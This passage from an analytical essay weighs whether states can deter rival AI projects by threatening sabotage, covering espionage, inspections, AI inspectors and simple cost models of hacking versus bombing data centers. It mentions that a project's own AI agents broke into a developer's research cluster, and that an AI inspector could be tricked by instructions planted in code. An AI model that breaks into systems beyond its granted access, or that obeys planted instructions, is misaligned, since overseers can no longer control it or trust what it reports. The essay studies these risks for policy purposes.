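These results are promising, but all the power readings were simulated. Other work with a similar rhythm would also set off the detector. A rival would normally need the owner's permission to install a meter, though Parshall thinks equipment further up the power line could pick up the same pattern. Hackers inside a power company might see it too, if the equipment took readings often enough. They would learn that someone was training a model, but not how good it was.

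### How capable the models are

For that, a state needs people inside the project or access to its communications. Hendrycks and colleagues think this is easy, writing that to spy on most AI companies, "all that is necessary is a Slack or iPhone zero-day". They give no examples, but the claim is plausible because a message reporting a model's test scores on Slack, a workplace messaging program, is far less protected than the model's weights. Spies could also get in physically. Lawfare describes American and Chinese companies renting space in the same data centers, where a spy could walk in and plant a device.

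MIRI objects that even developers have trouble judging what their models can do. For example, developers have not been able to predict how good the next model will be at finding software flaws. A model can also improve considerably after its main training, through further training or better software around it. A foreign government also has to interpret what it overhears.

Events in 2026 support this objection. AI beat the UK AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network much sooner than the institute expected, and OpenAI's staff took weeks to understand the warnings about their own agents. A spy who read the same warnings probably wouldn't have understood them any sooner.

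The objection is stronger against predicting a model's abilities than against measuring them. Once a model exists, a spy can steal its test results, and a thief with the weights can run new tests. But a rival that wants to stop a dangerous model has to act before it is finished, when there is nothing to test. The rival would then have to rely on indirect signs, such as how many chips the project gives to AI agents doing research and how much of that research people still do. A spy can report these facts more easily than a judgment about how intelligent a model is.

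### How defenses blind a rival

A project that shuts out saboteurs also closes most of these sources.

| Defense | What the rival loses | What may still leak |
|---|---|---|
| Air gap | Code, training records and test results | What staff say and write elsewhere |
| Vetting and compartments | Reports from recruited insiders | Gossip, and who is hiring whom |
| Fast bug fixing | Messages and files it reached through software flaws | Anything a person chooses to pass on |
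| Ban on phones in protected areas | Recordings of conversations | What staff repeat outside |
| On-site power plant | Readings from the public grid | The plant itself, visible from above |

Rivals can still see the project's building, so they know that a large project exists and roughly how much computing power it has, but they no longer know whether it is close to a breakthrough. Occasional leaks may not help them much, because the owner could plant false ones.

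News about progress is harder to contain than model weights, because a limit on outbound data can hold back large files but not short messages. Managers, officials and investors need to know how the project is doing, and most of them work outside its protected areas. A company that hardened its data centers but left its office practices unchanged might be difficult to sabotage but still fairly easy to spy on. A secret government program would give a rival fewer people to spy on.

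The essay *five counterintuitive insights from plan a* accepts that security conflicts with transparency but argues that governments could have much of both if they tried hard. That would require a project's owner to decide what outsiders may see and then show it to them.

### Inspections and AI inspectors

Inspections would let a project admit agreed visitors while keeping spies out. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries allowed unarmed flights over their territory to show that they were not hiding missile deployments. For declared AI sites, Koopmanschap and Barten describe resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, and power and network meters. Selected calculations would also be rerun to check that the owner had reported them truthfully. If doubts remain, inspectors can have the chips switched off and verify that they stay off.

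The owner's main worry is that inspectors will also spy or prepare sabotage. The same worry hampered negotiations over a ban on nuclear tests. War on the Rocks reports that earthquake sensors could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so a complete ban would have required on-site inspections. The two sides could not agree on how many to allow, and the treaty they signed in 1963 did not ban underground tests.

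AI might ease this problem. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest an AI inspector that examines a project's code and commands on-site and reports only whether the project is following the rules. The owner could erase the AI afterward, whereas a human inspector would remember what they saw. If the AI sent out one yes-or-no verdict a day, a year of verdicts would total 365 bits, or about 46 bytes. Even a dishonest inspector could therefore leak less than a line of text in a year.

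However, both sides would have to trust the inspector. The rival would worry that the owner had shown the inspector a fake system or planted instructions in the code to trick it. The owner would worry about giving full access to the project to a program that its rival had helped design. The inspector's access would have to be read-only to rule out sabotage. The inspector would also face MIRI's problem of judging capability. It could check a simple rule, such as a limit on the computing used for one training run, more reliably than it could decide whether a model was dangerous.

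The methods differ greatly in how close they are to use.

| Method | What it could show | Owner's consent | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Large sites and their construction | Not needed | In use |
| Infrared images | Whether a site is running | Not needed | Feasible within a year, by a 2025 estimate |
| Power grid data | Hidden sites | Needed, unless stolen | Proven on other hidden loads, not on AI chips |
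| On-site power meter | Training or other work | Needed | Simulations only |
| Dedicated checking hardware | Whether chips do what the owner declared | Needed | A few years away, with serious effort |
| AI inspectors | Whether a project follows a rule | Needed | "Speculative but increasingly plausible" in 2025 |

The estimate for dedicated hardware comes from *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025). Even under deliberately pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics, the paper concluded that governments could verify rules on AI work in data centers within a few years if they built and installed the equipment.

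Inspecting declared sites does not reveal undeclared ones. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) recommends combining satellite images and public information with visits to suspicious sites, and checking known data centers for hidden rooms. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check limits on research, some aimed at secret projects. Koopmanschap and Barten consider hidden sites the weakest point of any agreement. They have more confidence in tracking new chips, because only a few factories can make them.

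A rival also has to persuade the owner to accept inspections. Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of sabotage would provide the leverage. MIRI calls this circular, because a state cannot credibly threaten to punish violations that it can detect only through the inspections. Hardening weakens the leverage further, because the owner of a project that is difficult to sabotage has less reason to give in. The rival might have to offer access to its own data centers in return.

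## What the evidence means for deterrence

The debate over MAIM began in 2025, before Iranian drones hit Amazon's data centers and before AI could find thousands of software flaws. Both sides had to guess how hard it would be to sabotage an AI project. Later evidence supports some of each side's guesses. It also suggests that the risk of an attack depends heavily on which parts of a project the owner hardens first.

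### Whether delay is enough

This evidence can test Hendrycks and Khoja's claims that projects are vulnerable now, that hardening them would be slow and costly, and that sabotage is useful even if it only delays a project or signals alarm.

The claim about present vulnerability holds up well. Anthropic admits that its security doesn't cover state-backed attackers, and Amazon was still repairing its UAE region more than eight months after the drone strikes. The claim about hardening is only half right. New buildings, transformers and secure chips take years, but software can be fixed much faster. Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws in one month, and a project that controls its own machines could install fixes within days.

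Whether delay is enough depends on the size of the leader's advantage. Wildeford and Delaney put China about six months behind the United States in 2025. If sabotage cost the leader three months of progress a year and the follower lost nothing, that lead would be gone in

6 ÷ 3 = 2 years.

If the two sides slowed each other equally, the lead would stay the same. This is roughly what happened in the two tabletop exercises that MIRI cites. Delay therefore works best for a state that is good at sabotage and has little to lose if it is sabotaged in return. Delaney suggests that Russia may have more reason to attack than China, because Russia cannot otherwise compete in AI.

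Measuring a lead in months can also be misleading. A commenter on Wildeford's essay who defends the original strategy points out that a short gap in time can become a large gap in ability if AI research speeds up. If AI made research ten times faster, a six-month lead would equal five years of progress at the old pace. The same commenter counts theft as a kind of sabotage, since copying the leader's model also narrows the gap.

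For Hendrycks and Khoja, the threat of sabotage only has to delay the most dangerous projects for some years, until governments can move to an arrangement they can verify.

An attack sends a message only if the owner recognizes it as an attack, which weakens the claim about signaling. ByteDance's engineers often spent weeks looking for software bugs when the real cause was a faulty chip, and a careful saboteur would encourage that kind of mistake. Covert sabotage may therefore cause a long delay without warning anyone, while an open attack warns the owner, who can then find and fix the vulnerability. A single cyberattack is unlikely to both send a clear warning and cause a long delay, though an owner's caution can prolong the delay, as it did at OpenAI in 2026.

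### Seven conditions for a working threat

MIRI lists seven conditions for successful deterrence, drawing partly on work by Michael Mazarr of RAND. The table restates them for a rival that wants to deter an AI project, and gives MIRI's main doubt about each and the best reply to it.

| Condition | Doubt | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| The project must cross a red line to reach dominance | Research becomes automated gradually | Thousands of AIs doing research without people is a distinct activity |
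| The rival can see the line being crossed | Even developers misjudge their models | Staffing and chip use are easier to spy on than ability |
| The rival can explain where the line is | Nobody has defined it precisely | Vague lines can still deter |
| The rival can do enough damage | Sabotage delays projects but doesn't stop them | Delay may be enough if the lead is small |
| The rival is willing to attack | Open attacks risk war | Small attacks can prove resolve before larger ones |
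| The threat outweighs the prize | World dominance may seem worth almost any risk | Leaders dislike investing in a likely failure |
| The owner weighs costs and benefits | Fear, ambition or politics may prevail | The owner has to be responsive, not perfectly rational |

MIRI regards the red lines as the biggest problem, because a project's owner can make progress in small steps, none of which seems to justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that vague red lines can still deter. They note that American generals have said they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and that no rival has taken down the US power grid.

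The comparison has limits. Nobody knows whether that threat is why the grid is still running. A national blackout is also obvious immediately, whereas a foreign government could easily miss the week when an AI company stopped needing human researchers.

MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of large numbers of them in data centers. This fits what rivals can observe, since satellites can reveal a large site but not what its models can do. However, everyone would give up some of the benefits of advanced AI. Hendrycks and Khoja are also open to earlier lines, once inspections exist to check them.

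RAND researchers object to the threat itself. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* restates a March 2025 commentary that he wrote with Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller. They argued that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, and that a project that reached superintelligence before an attack could presumably block it. Each side would watch the other with near paranoia, and the result "could be a hair-trigger balance of AI terror."

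The point about hundreds of targets applies to a rival that wants to end AI development in the other country. A rival that wants to delay one frontier training run may need to disable only a few sites, at least until the owner spreads the work across more sites.

The point about paranoia is harder to answer. Mazarr notes that nuclear deterrence worked because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM depends on striking first. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that many complaints about MAIM are really complaints about racing to superintelligence, which would frighten rivals even if no one had proposed MAIM. They are right that the fear comes first, but a government that adopted MAIM would also prepare forces to hit data centers at short notice, and its rival would fear those forces too.

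### Delaney's estimates

Delaney puts numbers on the three premises described earlier:

- There is a 70 percent chance that China comes to expect near-total loss of power if the United States alone has superintelligence. Delaney expects Chinese awareness of AI to grow as the technology improves.
- If so, there is a 60 percent chance that China delays American AI development by at least six months. The logic of attacking is strong, but starting would be psychologically and institutionally difficult.
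- If that happens, there is a 60 percent chance that the United States backs down. Delaney thinks a determined China could do real damage without nuclear weapons, and that Washington would badly want to avoid a major war.

The chance that all three come true is

0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.25.

Multiplying the estimates doesn't require the premises to be "largely independent", as Delaney calls them, because each estimate already assumes the earlier premises are true. Some earlier premises do depend on expectations about later ones, though. China is less likely to attack if it expects fierce retaliation, and the United States might never race openly if it expected to be attacked and then to give in.

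The same numbers give the chance that the attacks succeed but the United States does not back down:

0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.17.

A one-in-six chance of this is worrying, since it includes the outcomes most likely to end in a large war.

Readers of Delaney's essay have argued for both higher and lower estimates. One puts the three chances at 90, 95 and 70 percent, or about 60 percent combined, but is referring to low-level attacks and doubts that they would slow the United States much. That reader puts the chance of direct strikes at only 20 percent. Another is considerably more skeptical of the first premise, because Chinese technology executives can always assure the leadership that the country is only slightly behind.

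The 60 percent for the second premise combines China's willingness to attack with its ability to cause a six-month delay, so hardening would reduce that figure. If good defenses halved it, the total would fall to about 13 percent, and probably further, because a well-defended United States would have less reason to back down.

Events in 2026 have made physical attacks easier to imagine than when Wildeford and Delaney wrote that most governments would consider missile strikes on data centers unacceptable. Iran has now carried out such strikes in the Gulf. In August, *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), urged the US government to study ways of stopping China from reaching human-level AI first, including preventive strikes on its data centers. This is one think tank's proposal, not US policy.

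### Four combinations of software and buildings

An owner can harden the software, the buildings, both or neither. A simple model shows how the choice affects a rival. Suppose the rival expects to lose L if the project succeeds. An attack has a chance p of delaying the project for long enough, and costs the rival C, including the risk of retaliation and war. Compared with accepting the project, the attack is worth

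pL − C.

The numbers in this example are invented. Let L be 100. Hacking costs 2 and works 50 percent of the time against soft software but 5 percent against hard software. Bombing costs 50 and works 80 percent of the time against soft buildings but 20 percent against hard ones.

| Software | Buildings | Value of hacking | Value of bombing | Rival's best attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft | Soft | 48 | 30 | Hack |
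| Soft | Hard | 48 | −30 | Hack |
| Hard | Soft | 3 | 30 | Bomb |
| Hard | Hard | 3 | −30 | Hack, with little hope |

A project that relied on AI to fix its bugs would end up in the dangerous situation described in the third row. Hacking would be nearly useless, so the rival would have to accept the project, negotiate or use force.

A state that accepts a rival's project can still compete with it. One reader of Delaney's essay expects a few years of constant low-level sabotage, until defenses become too effective for it to work. China, unwilling to escalate, would then focus on speeding up its own project, making the race faster and more secretive.

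As the owner hardens its project, negotiation becomes more attractive to the rival but gives it less leverage. When nothing is hardened, the rival can get 48 by hacking, so it would turn down any deal worth less. Its best attack is worth 30 when only the software is hardened and 3 when everything is, so the owner can offer less after each step. A deal is still possible in the third row, because both sides would be better off with an agreement worth 35 to the rival than with a bombed data center.

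As for force, software hardening lowers the amount of fear it takes to make bombing the best choice. With soft software, bombing beats hacking only if

0.8L − 50 > 0.5L − 2, or L > 160.

With hard software the condition is

0.8L − 50 > 0.05L − 2, or L > 64.

A rival at 100 would therefore switch from hacking to bombing. A rival at 50 would not bomb in any of the four cases, so the rival's beliefs can matter more than the defenses.

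A nuclear power has good reasons to be less afraid. James Fearon argues, in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), that even a huge lead in AI would not allow one nuclear state to invade another safely. An attacker could never test a disarming strike in advance, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons and keep their controls off any network. If leaders in Beijing and Washington believe this, neither should expect to lose everything by falling behind.

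A real rival has options that fall between hacking and bombing, such as withholding parts or paying someone to damage a substation. These make escalation to missiles more gradual, but a frightened rival is still left with more violent options each time the owner blocks an easier one.

### The argument for staying vulnerable

Some supporters of MAIM therefore want states to keep less violent options available. The 2025 strategy paper recommends that governments develop more ways to disable AI projects by hacking, so that they are less likely to need missiles. It also recommends agreed limits on fortification, like the limits the United States and the Soviet Union placed on missile defenses in the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty. The reasoning behind that treaty was that a side with good defenses might feel safe enough to attack, which would push the other to build more missiles.

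Avoiding missile strikes is also why Delaney advises people who prefer MAIM to an American race to forgo SL5. Forgoing it would also let rivals see more of what the project was doing.

The four-case model only partly supports the advice to stay vulnerable, because a rival can hack first and bomb later. If the rival bombs whenever hacking fails, a project with vulnerable software is bombed half the time and one with hardened software 95 percent of the time. Staying vulnerable would therefore roughly halve the risk of bombing. At Natanz, too, years of covert sabotage came before the bombs.

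Hendrycks and Khoja would treat hardening as a warning sign. If a state fortified its project and refused to talk, they say, others would have ample confirmation of its belligerent intentions. Mueller is much less worried. In his chapter of the 2025 collection, he says that most measures to protect AI from attack provide little offensive power, so they need not make a rival insecure. The two views differ on what the defenses are protecting. Rivals could reasonably be alarmed by defenses around a project that might produce decisive weapons, even though the same defenses around a hospital's computers would threaten nobody.

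Even a government that accepted the argument would struggle to carry it out:

- **Suppliers fix flaws anyway.** Microsoft, Cisco and Nvidia are searching their own products with AI. To keep its software soft, a project would have to refuse their updates.
- **Nobody can check.** Satellites could count missile defense sites, but no inspector can confirm that a rival has left a flaw unfixed.
- **Other attackers benefit too.** The same openings would help criminals, terrorists and the project's own AI agents, which have already broken into one developer's research cluster.
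- **The industry is large and private.** Mueller notes that much of American AI is redundant and belongs to several companies, so making it vulnerable enough to reassure China would be difficult both physically and politically.

The reader who defends MAIM on Wildeford's page suggests that states could agree to concentrate their computing power in a few places, which satellites could check. This physical vulnerability would be the easiest kind to verify but the most dangerous to rely on, because the buildings would stay easy to attack while AI hardened the software, and that combination is the most likely to lead to bombing.

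### Deterring the saboteur

A project's owner can also try to deter the attack, which is the other sense in which people call deterrence a last resort. The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked a national strategy for this kind of deterrence first in importance. (The ranking tables put it first, but its chapter heading says tenth, which may be a slip.) The strategy isn't among the ten most cost-effective priorities, because it would take a lot of coordination.

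The ranking comes from a workshop with 14 participants, held after interviews with senior experts. It shows what this group thinks is missing from American policy, but not whether such a strategy would work.

The strategy Gekker and colleagues describe would have two parts: a detailed, mostly classified document to guide government agencies, and a short public statement warning rivals to expect consequences such as sanctions. No office is responsible for writing it. They argue that a foreign government could now reasonably conclude that sabotaging an American AI company is an acceptable risk, because Washington has never said how it would respond.

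Mueller sorts the ways of preventing an attack into protection, threats and reassurance. He adds that a cheap attack may be worth trying even with a tiny chance of success. The last two rows of the table show this, as hacking a well-defended project is still worth 3.

A modest threat could change that. Suppose the owner would respond to a hack with sanctions that cost the rival 10, and has an even chance of proving who did it. The expected penalty is 5. Hacking would then be worth

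0.05 × 100 − 2 − 5 = −2

against hard software, but still 43 against soft software. Sanctions would therefore be far too weak to protect the projects of 2025 but might be enough to protect a hardened one. In the model, defenses make modest punishments effective.

The weak point for deterrence is proving who carried out an attack. Gekker and colleagues say that the US government usually works out who was behind a major cyberattack but has more trouble proving it in public. Mueller suggests, however, that attacks small enough to hide may also be too small to matter much. He also considers the ability to identify attackers useful under any strategy, since it doesn't threaten anyone who isn't attacking.

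Threatening to retaliate in kind would not deter a rival that is behind in AI. If China's best project is well behind America's, then losing both might suit China very well. Mueller compares this trade to giving up a rook to take an opponent's queen. To deter an attack, the owner of the leading project has to threaten something other than the rival's AI.

The existing threat may be strong enough to deter missile strikes. In the model, bombing soft buildings has a cost of 50 and stops being worthwhile above 80, and the prospect of war with a nuclear power could easily push the cost past that point. Delaney adds that the United States seems to have no way of knowing that a warhead on a Chinese long-range missile is not nuclear, so Beijing would have to worry that Washington would mistake a strike on a data center for the start of a nuclear war.

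Nuclear threats are less convincing against hackers. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. That possibility might deter an attack on the national power grid, but a threat of nuclear retaliation for corrupting a training run would not be credible.

The methods can also conflict. Mueller observes that a state might make its threats more believable by placing potential targets near civilians, so that a strike seems more likely to cause a war. Supporters of MAIM want data centers in remote areas so that a strike seems less likely to cause one. Explicit red lines also have a drawback, because a rival can see how far it can safely go.

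### Resilience without threats of sabotage

Some of the RAND researchers would drop the threat to sabotage a rival. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI development. Each country would also gather better intelligence, keep up in AI, and harden and disperse its data centers. Governments would prepare the rest of society for AI-driven accidents and attacks.

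In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026), Frelinger and Mueller likewise want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to develop counters to new AI-enabled weapons. They present this as a way to avoid disaster whichever country leads in AI, rather than to win or slow the race.

This approach avoids the hair trigger and asks owners to take steps they have other reasons to take. It also moves a project toward the fourth row of the table, where neither kind of attack looks promising. But software could become hard to attack years before the buildings do, so the project may have to pass through the third row first.

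Mazarr bases his proposal on the view that superintelligence will arrive through many small steps and unevenly across fields, so no single moment gives one side complete control. He says Chinese experts mostly see the contest this way already. If he is right, L is small and a government gives up little by promising not to attack. But if AI research suddenly speeds up, a frightened government would have good reason to break its promise.

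### A closing window

Forecasters now expect that speedup sooner. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicted in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. The SL5 Task Force wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. If both dates are right, a leading project will spend a year or two automating its research before it can keep out the most capable states.

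Neither date is firm. In 2025, Mueller did not expect human-level AI before the 2030s and thought it would take more than a few years to spread through economies and armies. But security projects also run late, and a rival's decisions depend on what its leaders believe about the dates.

A rival that expects its chance to disappear may attack before it is sure that it needs to. Suppose the rival thinks there is a chance q that the project threatens it, and that it will learn the truth by waiting. Using the earlier numbers, hacking soft software now is worth

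50q − 2.

If the software will stay soft, the rival can wait and hack only if the threat is real, which is worth 48q. Since q can't exceed 1, waiting is always at least as good. But if the owner is about to harden the software, a later hack is worth only 3q, and attacking now is better whenever

50q − 2 > 3q, or q > 0.04.

If a rival expects defenses to improve, it will launch a cyberattack on a 4 percent suspicion, when it would otherwise have waited for certainty. Bombing is different because the rival would lose so much by doing it. Even if the owner were about to harden the buildings, bombing now would be worthwhile only if 80q exceeded 50, so the rival would have to be more than 62.5 percent sure.

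An announced plan to harden software is therefore more likely to provoke early hacking than early bombing. Spies might also plant hidden access while they still can, hoping it survives the hardening. Hacking is less dangerous than a missile strike, though Mueller warns that incidents short of war can escalate into a small war.

If superintelligence could block any attack, as the RAND commentary suggested, even a rival that planned to bomb the project would have to do so before it was finished, however poorly protected its buildings were. Mueller gives Japan in 1941 as an example of a state that started a disastrous war because it thought the alternative was worse. The leading state might also be tempted to attack. Burdette and Demelash ask in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* whether states might go to war to secure the advantages of advanced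 AI for themselves, as well as to deny them to others.

An owner can reduce the temptation by hardening the project before it looks threatening. Routine bug fixing in 2026 alarms hardly anyone, but a sudden effort to seal off a data center in 2027, just as AI takes over the research, would look like preparation for a bid for dominance. An owner who starts hardening too late could postpone automated research until the defenses are ready. If the dates above are right, the delay would last a year or two, longer than the entire lead that Wildeford and Delaney thought the United States had.
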